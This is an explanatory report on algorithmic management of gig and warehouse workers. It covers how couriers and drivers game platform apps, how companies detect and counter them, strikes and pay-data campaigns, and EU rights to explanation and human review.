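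Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says it never used the study. It also cites a case in which Washington State accused it of wilfully exposing workers to physical strain. After six weeks of testimony, a judge ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the ruling survived an appeal. This weakens the claim that the danger is proven, but it does not show that the work is safe. The records to 2023 show that workers were injured more often at Amazon than at other warehouses. It is still uncertain how much of the difference comes from pace, and Amazon holds most of the data that could be used to find out.

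### Quitting

Many workers respond by leaving. A 2021 *New York Times* investigation found that even before the pandemic, Amazon was losing about 3 per cent of its hourly workers every week, or around 150 per cent a year. *Amazon's relentless worker churn* (Axios, 2021) equates this to replacing the whole hourly workforce every eight months. *Dead-End Jobs* (2022), by the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, estimated Amazon's warehouse turnover in New Jersey at 124 per cent in 2020, almost double the rate at other companies' warehouses there. The estimate used figures for all warehouse workers in five counties where Amazon employed about half of them or more.

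Annual turnover can reach 150 per cent even if half the workers stay all year. In a warehouse with 100 jobs, 150 people leave if 50 of those jobs are each vacated three times. Turnover figures also normally include dismissals and seasonal jobs that end, so they overstate how many people chose to go. The Independent's *Staff turnover at Amazon warehouses is staggeringly high, according to NYT investigation* lists the fast pace and digital monitoring among the causes.

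Quitting puts pressure on an employer that wants to keep its staff, but Amazon encouraged people to leave, according to the *NY Times*. It stopped automatic raises after three years, offered bonuses to those who quit and limited promotion. A former executive said that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, saw an entrenched workforce as "a march to mediocrity". The company also regarded long-serving workers as a possible source of discontent. High turnover could still hurt Amazon if it ran short of recruits, and the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, notes that some executives worried about this.

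When a worker leaves, those who stay can lose someone who understood the system. Amazon does not always explain its tracking to new recruits, and several of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees had to work it out from a manager's remark, a colleague or an online forum. If 3 per cent of workers leave every week and everyone is equally likely to go, about 45 of 100 recruits remain after six months and 20 after a year. All 16 interviewees had worked for Amazon for at least six months, so they probably knew more tricks than a typical recruit.

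Workers rarely traded advice in person, because the pace of work and the layout of their stations left little chance to talk. On the forums, workers can still learn a trick after the person who invented it has left. The forums are less help in dealing with a particular manager, whose trust a worker has to earn in person. In a warehouse full of newcomers, few people can remember whether the rate used to be lower.

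## What do companies do when workers game the system?

Companies ignore some gaming, punish some, and redesign their apps so that some of it no longer benefits workers. Amazon has little reason to stop warehouse tricks that keep output high, but a courier who fakes a location or holds out for a higher fee can make a delivery platform lose money or customers.

Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed 17 managers who decide how platforms respond when workers game the system. They held 37 interviews between July 2023 and April 2024. Together, the managers had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms, in jobs ranging from machine learning to public affairs. The researchers divide a platform's reaction into three stages: noticing that something odd is happening, framing it (deciding what kind of act it is), and acting.

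### How managers find out

Platforms record every order, but managers said they often discovered a tactic by luck, because a few strange transactions are hard to spot among many ordinary ones. One manager said it was really difficult to see a problem in one or two weeks, which suggests that a new tactic can go unnoticed for at least that long.

Managers also see results in the data without seeing how workers achieved them. They may see a courier who completes an implausible number of orders in a short time, or a payment with no matching delivery. In one scheme, couriers posed as customers, ordered food, collected it and then cancelled the order. The platform had to pay the restaurant, which passed some of the money to the couriers.

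Managers can spot a tactic much more easily once couriers across a whole market use it, because it then shifts the platform's overall figures. When workers refuse orders together to raise fees, managers will notice sooner as more people join in. A courier who quietly fakes a location may get away with it for longer, but other couriers don't benefit.

Managers first check whether their own software is at fault, then test other explanations. To find out whether a courier had really been at a restaurant, one manager looked at whether the phone was on Wi-Fi or a mobile network, and at the signal strength. Another would ask the restaurant. Managers then sort what they find into three groups, which they treat differently:

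| Managers' label | Examples | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Faking a location, sharing accounts, triggering higher fees | New app versions, face checks, fee ceilings |
| Fraud | Placing fake orders, keeping food marked as delivered | Handover codes, risk scores, warnings and blocks |
| Industrial action | Strikes and collective log-offs | Talks, fewer restaurants in the app, a pause in software updates |

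The same act can fall under more than one label. If forty couriers log off at once, they may be trying to raise the next fee or going on strike. One manager said that if couriers gave no notice, the company might assume a competitor was paying more that evening.

Managers also tolerate some losses. One estimated that fraud at a healthy business is under 1 per cent. Another recalled that in 2015 and 2016 nobody at the company cared about fraud because the business was growing. A manager said anti-fraud staff still clash with the heads of national operations, whose targets reward growth. When a tactic lasts for years, the reason may therefore be the company's priorities more than the couriers' ingenuity.

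### Making a trick stop paying

When couriers refused orders to push up the fee, one platform responded by capping offers at £45. It also tells the customer that no rider is available if couriers keep refusing an order for more than 15 minutes. The time limit probably matters more than the cap. If an order started at £4, each refusal added 50p, and each courier took 30 seconds to refuse, the fee would reach only £19 after 15 minutes.

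The same platform introduced a two-digit code for couriers to enter when they hand over the food. A manager said this cut the rate of orders marked as delivered but never received to a tenth of its earlier level. Entering the code also takes every honest courier a little time at the door.

Penalties can work even if the platform rarely catches anyone. One manager described blocking couriers for a couple of hours and tying the rule to their bonuses so that fraud would be unprofitable. If, for example, a trick earns £3 and a block costs £30 in lost work, the trick loses money on average once the platform catches more than one attempt in ten. Couriers who persist usually receive a notice, then a warning, then a temporary block, and are finally deactivated.

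Companies use other methods during strikes. When too few couriers are working, software can remove restaurants from the app so that customers don't place orders nobody will deliver. At least one platform also stops updating its software during a strike, in case a fault unrelated to the strike leads to headlines about couriers bringing down the service. A manager estimated that one strike before Valentine's Day had cost about 13,000. He called this "peanuts" and was more worried about investors.

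### Two redesigns at Uber

A company may wait a long time before it acts, as Uber did in California. As part of its campaign to keep drivers classified as independent contractors, Uber began showing them the fare, destination and distance before they accepted a trip. It also told them in *Keeping you in the driver's seat* that refusing trips would no longer affect their status in its rewards programme.

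Drivers used the information to choose which requests to accept. According to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*, Uber told the San Francisco Chronicle in 2021 that a third of its drivers in the state refused more than 80 per cent of requests. In May of that year, the company restricted the information to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests, and counted cancellations as refusals. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) justified the rule by citing a 56 per cent increase in pickup times. Uber had tested solutions for a few months but introduced this one across California in a day.

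Hector Castellanos, a driver quoted in The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021), said the feature that showed trip details now seemed useless to him because he had to accept most rides. Drivers could still refuse half, but those who refused more lost the details and had to accept trips without them to get them back. Uber blamed refusals for the longer pickups, but the shortage of drivers as the pandemic eased would have lengthened pickups anyway.

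Uber's other redesign made refusing trips less profitable without punishing it. Surge pricing used to multiply a driver's pay for the whole trip, so long trips were especially valuable during a surge and drivers could gain by rejecting short ones. Uber switched to adding a fixed sum instead, and *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) sets out the theory behind the change. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and a university.

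Suppose a surge is about to end. One driver gets an hour-long trip that normally pays $40, and another gets a 15-minute trip that normally pays $10, followed by three more like it at the ordinary price. The table shows what each earns in the hour if neither has to wait between trips:

| Type of surge | Driver with the long trip | Driver with short trips |
|---|---|---|
| Pay multiplied by 1.5 | $60.00 | $45.00 |
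| $12.50 added to the surge trip | $52.50 | $52.50 |

Uber pays $105 either way, but under the fixed sum the second driver has no reason to turn down the short trip. If the surge lasts longer, short trips can pay better, because the driver collects the fixed sum more than once. Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the idea on data from RideAustin, another ride-hailing service, and found that fixed sums matched the value of trips better than multipliers did.

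The change also helped drivers who were not selective about trips, since they had been getting more of the ones that others rejected. But it did not remove the incentive to create a surge.

### Does resistance train the system?

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers who exploit a gap in the software reveal it to the company. The company then closes the gap, often with a rule that applies to everyone, so honest couriers also face fee ceilings and closer location tracking. On this view, workers test and debug the system that controls them, and do so for free. Over time they have less room to use the app in ways the company did not intend.

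The interviews support the first part of this argument well, because managers described particular tactics and the changes that followed. They are weaker evidence that workers' room to manoeuvre shrinks overall. The researchers recruited nine interviewees from the 89 people they approached on LinkedIn and found the rest through contacts and referrals. Ten of the 17 managers worked at, or had most recently left, the same platform. Managers may also exaggerate how well their fixes work, and the researchers had no company data to check their claims against.

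Several managers doubted that they were winning. One said that as soon as the company stopped one tactic, "another door will open up", and another called it a game of cat and mouse. If workers find new gaps as fast as companies close old ones, the rules get more complicated, but workers don't necessarily gain less. To check this, researchers would need to follow the same platform for years and record how much workers gained from each tactic before and after the company reacted.

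Log-offs continued after Uber learned of them. In a 2017 statement to The Telegraph, quoted by the security company Sophos, Uber said that the practice was not widespread and that it had technical safeguards against it. Two years later it gave almost the same answer to Youn and Theodorou (2019), in *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*. By then the drivers at Reagan National Airport were describing surges of $10, $12 and sometimes $19. Uber may have been unable to stop the log-offs, or may have thought that stopping them was not worth the effort.

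Closing a loophole can also provoke workers. In 2021, DoorDash drivers used an outside app called Para to see the tips DoorDash was hiding. According to Data & Society's *Deliver Us from Tip Theft* (2021), DoorDash changed its code to block Para in early July, but drivers had downloaded the app 250,000 times by 24 July. DoorDash said Para was taking data without permission and endangering privacy. WHYY's *Why DoorDash drivers went on strike* reports that Para stopped working in mid-July, and that drivers went on strike on 31 July to demand higher pay and to see their tips in advance. One driver said many workers "woke up when Para stopped working", though nobody knows how many took part in the strike.

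New controls don't always make workers worse off. Couriers who fake their location or run several accounts take deliveries away from others, so stopping them may help most couriers. Platforms might also have introduced face checks even if no courier had gamed the pay system, because customers and restaurants want to know who the courier is.

### Changing who does the work

A platform can also weaken resistance without targeting any particular tactic. For *Disconnecting labour* (2022), Mendonça and Kougiannou followed a delivery company in a British city from February to December 2019. They interviewed 29 couriers and two managers, sat in on nine meetings of the Food Courier Network, and read the group's online chats. During that time the company made two major changes to its app.

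Couriers had been booking shifts in advance, and the app limited how many could work in each time slot. The company replaced this with free login, which let anyone work at any time, and took on many more couriers. One courier used to reject orders until the pay was good enough, knowing that another order would appear within a minute. After the change, he accepted everything. With so many others waiting, refusing orders no longer led to better pay, even though the company had not banned refusals or capped the fee.

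Free login suited people who wanted occasional work, and 11 of the couriers welcomed the chance to earn more. But 11 said they had to work longer hours to make up for fewer orders, and six talked about quitting. The Food Courier Network lost organisers to long hours and resignations, and attendance at its meetings and protests fell. Of the eight occasional couriers interviewed, three had never heard of the network and the other five took no part in it.

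The company later gave moped riders priority over cyclists for orders. Cyclists resented this, while moped riders thought it fair because they could travel further and had to pay for petrol and insurance. The two groups began to protest separately, and moped riders were more likely to work through the network's strikes.

The company may not have made these changes to divide its couriers. One manager said the booking system was complicated to run, and mopeds are faster over long distances. But the same manager had noticed that protesters tended to be experienced couriers, and expected new ones to "bring fewer disturbances". The study covers one city and does not compare it with a place that kept the booking system, so other things may have contributed to the network's decline. Mendonça and Kougiannou were there before and after the change, so unlike most interview researchers, they did not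 have to rely on people's memories.

### What each side has to work with

Workers can spread a trick through a group chat in an evening, and they know exactly how it works while managers are still guessing. Companies take longer to decide how to respond. Managers told Dasgupta and colleagues that engineers, lawyers and public-affairs staff all discuss new controls, because a rule that stops cheats may also delay deliveries or break employment law. Once a company has decided, it can change the app for everyone overnight, and couriers find out when they next open it.

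The company can also test a rule on thousands of trips before introducing it, as Uber did in California. Drivers have only their own records unless they pool them, as Uber's British drivers did for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*.

When a platform wrongly blocks a worker for cheating, the worker usually loses far more than the platform does. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 couriers cheat, and its software flags 90 per cent of the cheats but also 2 per cent of the honest couriers. It will flag 90 cheats and 198 honest couriers. Blocking them all would remove under 3 per cent of the platform's workforce, but each of the 198 honest couriers would lose an income.

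Correcting such a mistake can be hard. An Amazon Flex driver told Data & Society that her rating fell after a delay at the warehouse forced her to return packages. She contacted about four people at the company without success. Other drivers said it was not worth spending an hour to claim pay for an extra 30 minutes of driving.

Either side can walk away, but a platform with plenty of applicants loses little when one worker goes. In 2021, when many drivers stayed away at once, the shortage brought some drivers more money for a while but did not stop Uber from tightening its rules. The Markup reports that Uber set aside $250 million for bonuses and earnings guarantees, and that Lyft offered up to $2,000 to new drivers in some cities. Neither company raised its basic rates, and Uber told drivers that the higher earnings were probably temporary. Uber also restricted trip details in California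 during the shortage.

### Has machine learning made companies faster?

Machine learning can check far more transactions for unusual patterns than people can, so it should help companies notice gaming sooner. A manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that detection systems had become robust only in the previous four or five years. But managers at companies that already used machine learning still spoke of finding workers' tactics by chance.

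DoorDash announced in December 2024 that it was using machine learning to detect people working on someone else's account. Its monthly deactivations for account sharing had more than doubled in a year, and it was blocking about 4,600 attempts a week by deactivated couriers to return. These figures suggest more enforcement but not necessarily faster detection, since account sharing may also have grown and the company cannot count the people it fails to catch. According to Restaurant Dive, flagged couriers must verify their identity again, and a person reviews the cases of those who fail.

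Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* (2026) explains that models such as the one predicting arrival times learn from past trips and improve as conditions change. A pricing model might adapt to drivers' tactics in the same way, before any manager has noticed them, but platforms do not appear to have published how long they take to detect a tactic or respond to it, with or without machine learning. They could work this out by comparing the date when a tactic first appears in their data with the date of the fix. Even far better detection would not have sped up Uber's decision in California much, because the company could already count every refusal.

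Workers can influence a system that learns from what they do. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) mathematically models groups of people who agree to change the data they give a company, which then trains its algorithm on a mixture of altered and ordinary data. Suppose a platform estimates delivery times from the average, and deliveries take 20 minutes. If a fifth of couriers start taking 30 minutes, the average rises to 22, and every courier gets two more minutes per order. This fails if the company notices the slow couriers and excludes their data. With several groups, the effects can cancel out, for instance if moped riders speed up to win more orders while cyclists slow down.

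## What have workers won by acting together?

When drivers, couriers and warehouse workers have won something by acting together, it has usually been money, such as a raise or the partial reversal of a pay cut. They have seldom won a say over the software, and those who did usually had a law or collective agreement supporting them. Many won nothing, and Williams and Rani report that about two-thirds of the drivers and couriers who had joined protests told the ILO they had not yet achieved their aims.

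### When a grievance becomes a strike

China's two biggest food-delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, use two kinds of courier. Some work from a station, where they have colleagues and a supervisor. Others, whom researchers call gig couriers, work alone and get their orders from the app. The Harvard sociologist Ya-Wen Lei compared the two in a 2021 study based on fieldwork, 68 interviews and 87 strikes and other mobilisations. She told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that gig couriers protested more often, although they hardly knew one another.

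Lei traces much of the gig couriers' anger to the design of the platform. A station courier can take a complaint about an unfair fine to a supervisor, who may resolve it. A gig courier has no manager to meet and has signed a contract that lets the company change fees and rules without asking. When the company cuts the fee, couriers across the city see the same change in the app and know the company made it.

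The protests still needed organisers. Typically, four or five couriers who had met through chat groups formed a core and planned the action over dinner after work. Those who started strikes tended to work full-time and earn more than others, and some had learned in factories how to protest. The core group recruited about ten more people to patrol the streets. These patrols tried to stop the kind of defection that also undermines drivers' log-offs by attacking couriers who kept working or damaging their scooters.

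Station couriers may strike more than Lei's comparison suggests. In *The Old Conflict in the New Economy*, Zhao and Luo (2023) studied couriers in south China who work for outside agencies under human supervisors. They found that this arrangement often triggers strikes but largely hides them. A walkout against a local agency is less likely to make the news than one against Meituan.

Other strikes are designed to be invisible to the public. Dean (2021) describes research by Chuxuan Liu and Eli Friedman on "mini-strikes" at Ele.me, in which small groups of couriers use the messaging app WeChat to coordinate a brief stoppage without having to gather anywhere. These strikes did not always succeed.

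Workers often don't act together even when they share a grievance and a chat group. *Identity in the Gig Economy* found that working under the same platform conditions did not reliably lead couriers to form a community or act collectively, partly because they differed in how much they depended on the income. The study draws on 26 interviews with couriers in 2014 and 2015 and on observation of two private Facebook groups. Many couriers also leave before they could benefit from a campaign. According to Plough's *Building Solidarity in Europe's Gig Economy* (2025), most riders count their time in food delivery in months.

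### How many protests, and where?

The Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest is a database compiled mainly from online news. Bessa, Joyce and colleagues used it to count 1,271 protests in ride-hailing, food delivery, courier services and grocery delivery between January 2017 and July 2020. Williams and Rani report that the total had passed 1,938, in 57 countries, by the end of 2022.

These totals work out to about 30 protests a month in the first period and 23 a month afterwards. The decline may not be real, because journalists may report fewer protests once they are no longer a novelty. The index would also miss most mini-strikes.

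Pay was the most important cause of the protests. The ILO's surveys found the same among drivers and couriers who took part, but some also wanted to change the bonus rules or stop deactivations. For these workers, disputes about money overlap with disputes about the algorithm, because the software decides who gets a bonus.

Williams and Rani found that organised protest is more common in work tied to a place. Drivers and couriers wait outside the same restaurants and airports, where they can compare complaints, and can disrupt a city's transport by stopping work. Online freelancers compete worldwide with people they never meet. In the ILO's survey, 83 per cent of freelancers had never asked a union, professional association or similar organisation for help with their platform work.

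Even among drivers and couriers, few had ever joined a protest or a collective log-off. About 9 per cent of taxi drivers and 3.4 per cent of delivery workers had done so. Among taxi drivers, the share varied by country, from 33 per cent in Morocco and 29 per cent in Chile to 0.5 per cent in Mexico and none in Uganda. The interviewers recruited people at places such as petrol stations and shopping malls, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between countries.

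Far more workers belonged to chat groups (28 per cent of taxi drivers and 33 per cent of delivery workers). They used them to exchange tips on bonuses, warn each other about dangerous areas and ask for help when the app failed. Chat groups mostly help workers cope with the job as it is, though they can also help to start a strike.

### What strikes and union drives won

The Chinese couriers in Lei's study demanded that platforms reverse changes to their pay rules. The companies backed down several times, at least in part. But the couriers' contracts still allowed the companies to change the rules on their own, so they could cut pay again once a strike ended.

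Instacart's American shoppers won a different kind of concession. Some customers offered a large tip to attract a shopper and then reduced it after the delivery, which workers call tip-baiting. The Gig Workers Collective, a campaign group, persuaded four senators to call for a federal investigation into tipping on the platform. Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants* reports that Instacart then began closing tip-baiters' accounts. This protected shoppers from dishonest customers, but it cost Instacart little and did not change its pay formula.

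In October 2021 the group asked customers to boycott the app and workers to walk off the job. An Instacart spokeswoman told The Markup that the group's earlier actions had not disrupted the service at all (*Why Are Some Instacart Workers Calling for an App Boycott*, 2021). Instacart had good reason to play the actions down, but many workers could have stopped for a day without customers noticing if enough others took their orders.

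Online workers have won a concession too. People who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website used a forum called Dynamo to organise a campaign of personal letters to Jeff Bezos. The campaign attracted press coverage, and Amazon changed the default payment method from cheques to direct deposit. This made getting paid more convenient but did not raise the pay for each task.

The best-known union drive took place at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island in New York. In April 2022 its workers voted by 2,654 to 2,131 to join the new Amazon Labor Union, which wanted a minimum of $30 an hour and longer breaks. American law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union, but not to reach an agreement. Amazon contested the result and refused to bargain. The union joined the much larger Teamsters in 2024, and workers at JFK8 went on strike that December, still without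 a contract.

Delay favours an employer with high turnover. At Amazon's pre-pandemic turnover rate, only about four in 100 voters would have remained two years later. The real figure was probably higher, because long-serving workers are less likely to quit. Even so, the union had to keep winning over workers who had joined after the original campaign.

### Pooling pay records

Until the spring of 2020, the American grocery-delivery company Shipt paid its workers, whom it calls shoppers, $5 per order plus 7.5 per cent of the order's value. It then began testing an undisclosed formula that it said would better reflect the effort each order took. Many shoppers thought their pay had fallen, but each could see only their own orders.

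Organisers asked shoppers for screenshots of their pay histories and spent hours typing the figures into a spreadsheet. The Shipt Calculator replaced this work (Calacci and Pentland, 2022). Shoppers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software read the value, pay and tip of each order, then calculated what the old formula would have paid. One order worth $187.55 had earned the shopper $14.00, but would have earned $19.07 under the old formula. If the two amounts matched, the tool classed the order as paid under the old formula, and otherwise under the new one.

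Shoppers who sent in at least ten orders could ask for a summary of how the change had affected them. They could also see average pay in their area if at least ten other shoppers there had signed up.

The final data covered 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers. The new formula paid the average shopper 57 cents more per order, but 42 per cent of shoppers earned less than they would have under the old one. Half of those lost at least a tenth of their pay. Because the old formula was public, any shopper could have worked out their own gain or loss by hand, but they had to pool their records to see that the new formula had cut pay for so many while raising the average.

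The Calculator did not reveal the new formula. Calacci and Pentland ruled out a pattern by state but could not find out what the shoppers who lost pay had in common. Organisers had recruited the shoppers, so people who already suspected a pay cut may have been more likely to take part. The software also misread some screenshots, and a misread payment could make an order paid under the old formula look like one paid under the new formula. The researchers removed orders whose figures did not add up, which would have caught many of these errors.

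*Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, the campaign's own October 2020 report, said the losses were spreading and that 60 per cent of shoppers had earned less in the latest week. Shipt replied that some orders paid more and others less, but that average base pay had stayed consistent, according to Noor in *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*. As with Uber's take rate in the Oxford audit, the average could be stable and the workers' complaint still true. The campaign did not stop Shipt from completing its switch to the new formula that autumn.

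A second tool, FairFare, contributed to a campaign that did change the law. In 2023, a union in Colorado failed to get a bill on ride-hailing transparency passed. Some of its organisers thought legislators had believed the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data. So the union worked with university researchers to measure Uber's take rate, the share of fares the company keeps.

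The researchers first suggested putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because they could lose their account if a passenger complained. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the safer method the researchers adopted instead. Drivers visit a website, consent to share their data and log in to their Uber account through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records. Argyle supplies the passenger's price and the driver's pay for past trips. The website asks drivers to guess the share of fares that Uber keeps, then shows them the real figure. The researchers combine everyone's trips into reports for the union.

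The union's 45 participating drivers made 76,625 trips between 2017 and 2024, and Uber's average take rate on those trips was 30 per cent. Drivers who answered the survey guessed 55 per cent on average. The actual figure for them was 33 per cent, which was still more than the 21 per cent they considered fair.

The researchers left out trips on which Uber lost money, which raises the average. The Oxford audit included those trips. Calacci and colleagues also say that Uber keeps a larger share on airport and surge trips. The most common take rate is higher for both types of trip, but the averages hardly differ, at 29 per cent for airport trips and 31 per cent for surge trips.

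Uber's take rate for 45 drivers in one state peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022, fell to about 24 per cent by early 2024, and then rose again. A sample of 45 drivers from one state cannot establish Uber's national take rate. The National Employment Law Project (2025) cites a Columbia Business School study that found the opposite trend, a rise from about 32 per cent when Uber introduced upfront pricing to 42 per cent by the end of 2024.

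The union's second attempt at a law succeeded in June 2024, when Colorado's governor signed the bill. Since February 2025, ride-hailing companies there have had to show drivers and passengers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The law sets no minimum pay and doesn't limit the share of the fare that companies keep.

It is hard to say how much FairFare contributed. The two organisers the researchers interviewed said it had helped them negotiate and had influenced the wording of the bill, but the researchers could not trace any phrase to their data. One researcher also worked part-time for the union, and the team acknowledges that organisers may have been reluctant to criticise the tool. The organisers' most useful evidence was individual trips on which Uber had kept 80 per cent or more, because averages made the problem look less dramatic.

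Uber then changed its app in Colorado. OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* reports that passengers could no longer tip during a ride, and that drivers with high acceptance rates lost the option to choose which areas to work in. Uber blamed the law, but drivers pointed out that it didn't require the company to remove tipping during rides. Many drivers saw the loss of area preferences as retaliation. They had won the right to see how Uber divides the fare, but Uber still decided the split and which features drivers could use.

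### Bargaining over the software

Some workers can negotiate over a system before their employer introduces it. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs its consent to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

This right covers only monitoring by the employer. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

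App-based workers may have to fight for a works council first. Riders at Gorillas, a grocery-delivery company in Berlin, held unofficial strikes in 2021 over pay, equipment and sudden dismissals. Gorillas dismissed many of the strikers and went to court to stop a works-council election. It lost, and the riders elected their council that November. A year later the Turkish company Getir bought Gorillas, and in 2024 it withdrew from Germany, so the riders lost their jobs and their council.

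In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD study, Milanez (2025) tested whether consultation can produce a system that suits both firms and workers. The experiment, run in three German manufacturing firms, simulated an algorithmic management system and varied it in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works-council representatives discussed the options and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the firm's productivity gains and make the jobs better.

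This is encouraging evidence that the two aims need not conflict. But the experiment didn't have anyone work under the chosen design for months, or give managers a chance to speed it up after a bad quarter. The people who negotiated the design also judged its effects. German managers are used to needing a works council's consent, so they may take consultation more seriously than managers who can ignore the result. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

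Evidence from real workplaces in the Nordic countries supports the same conclusion. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), harms from algorithmic management, including stress, heavier workloads and lower job satisfaction, are smaller where workers have substantial influence over company decisions and take part in introducing the system. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and has an interest in this conclusion. Firms that give workers influence may also treat them better in other ways, which would make the software seem less harmful there than elsewhere.

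Most workers do not have that kind of influence. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers about these tools, but TUAC notes that the firms mainly consulted managers.

A few unions have won rules on employers' software in collective agreements. In Spain, Just Eat agreed with two unions to set up a joint "Algorithm Commission" and to inform couriers about how it uses their data. The commission lets couriers' representatives question the software's settings, but Just Eat still runs the software. A Danish agreement for transport workers, including those on platforms, bans employers from using phones or other devices to track them in their free time, although it does not protect employees who drive company vehicles.

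### Where organising is dangerous

Strikers at the Turkish delivery company Trendyol won a raise of about 40 per cent in 2022, but participants faced dismissal and exclusion from the app, according to Erbil and Özbilgin's *Silenced by design* (2026). Official inflation was close to 50 per cent a year at the time, so for couriers whose pay had last risen a year earlier, the new pay still bought less than the old pay had then.

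Erbil and Özbilgin interviewed 41 gig workers, including couriers, drivers and online freelancers. Many others were too wary to talk, so the researchers relied on personal introductions. They describe workers who had no channel for complaints, blamed themselves for bad scores and obeyed in advance to avoid penalties. Workers still shared information and supported one another in encrypted chat groups, where the company could not see them.

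The researchers argue that the apps and the state reinforce each other. Most couriers are legally self-employed, so employment law does not cover them. A union may bargain only if it represents at least 1 per cent of the workers in its sector, and the government regularly suspends strikes on national security grounds. Erbil and Özbilgin acknowledge that silence at work is much older than the apps. Some interviewees preferred platform work to their previous factory or shop jobs. The study has no comparison group in a freer country, so it is unclear from the interviews how much of the silence comes from the software.

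Couriers in China face similar risks. Lei told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the authorities have tolerated small strikes because these do not threaten social stability. But in February 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, a courier who ran chat groups with thousands of members and had publicly criticised Ele.me's bonus scheme. They held him until early 2022.

Chinese couriers have gained more from public anger at the companies. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into delivery algorithms. It reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Couriers ran red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid fines for lateness, and the software then used their faster times to set shorter deadlines for everyone.

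The article spread widely, and both companies responded within about a day. Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Many people objected that the company was asking customers to fix a problem it had created. Meituan promised couriers eight minutes of flexibility. A year later, after the government told platforms not to base their targets on the strictest possible calculation, Meituan published an outline of how it sets delivery times. It said it calculates several estimates and gives couriers the longest. It later promised to stop fining couriers for late deliveries by the end of 2025.

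An extra eight minutes would help a courier only if Meituan did not also shorten the original estimate or add another order to the trip. To show whether couriers gained time, the company could publish its delivery time limits for the same distances before and after each promise, along with the number of orders couriers carried at once.

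## Do rights to information, explanation and human review protect workers?

These rights have exposed practices that workers could previously only suspect, and some companies have dropped those practices. The rights have much less often restored a worker's account or lost pay. Meituan decided how much to tell couriers about its delivery times. In the European Union, two laws limit companies' freedom to make that decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered personal data of all kinds since 2018. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through platforms, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

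### Four rights

Under the GDPR, workers can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and the company must usually provide it within a month. For a driver, that includes trips, ratings and any fraud score on the account. Uber's British drivers got the records used in the Oxford audit through the UK version of this right. The directive also lets workers take their data, including ratings, to another platform, though the new platform doesn't have to take the ratings into account.

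Workers can also demand an explanation under the GDPR, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this phrase in February 2025, in the case of a customer in Austria whom a phone company had refused because of a credit score. It ruled that a company must describe, in terms an ordinary person can follow, which data it used and how they led to the result, and that a formula alone is not enough. The directive requires platforms to explain their systems without being asked, including the main factors and how much each one counts, even when the software only supports a human decision.

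Human review is the right that matters most to someone who has just lost an account. Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the GDPR allows companies to score drivers and deactivate them. But it forbids them to leave a decision as serious as deactivation entirely to software, unless an exception applies, such as the driver's explicit consent. Even then, the driver can ask for a person to review the case. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened this rule in 2025.

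The protection depends largely on what counts as a human decision. If a supervisor approves every account closure that the software proposes, the company can argue that the supervisor decided. The Court of Justice made this argument harder to sustain in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The directive is stricter. Only a person may suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day this takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks.

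The fourth right belongs to workers' representatives. The GDPR gives them very little, but the directive requires platforms to inform and consult them before introducing an automated system or changing it substantially. Consultation is of little use where nobody represents the workers. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for talking to one another, which would help couriers who now have to find each other outside restaurants.

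The directive does not cover ordinary employers, so an Amazon picker in Germany relies on the GDPR and whatever a works council can negotiate. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, explains that the directive's article on reviewing decisions also excludes platform workers who count as business users under another EU regulation. That regulation gives them a complaint procedure and requires platforms to disclose the main factors behind their ranking, but lets platforms withhold details that would help people manipulate the rankings.

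### What Uber and Ola drivers won in Amsterdam

British and Portuguese drivers invoked their GDPR rights in the Dutch courts against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain. The App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange supported them. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed these cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this review as human involvement.

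The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely disagreed in April 2023. It concluded that the reviewers' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had and the drivers had no chance to give their side. It also ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate work and set pay, and ordered Ola to explain its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". Both companies had argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court gave more weight to how unexplained penalties affected drivers.

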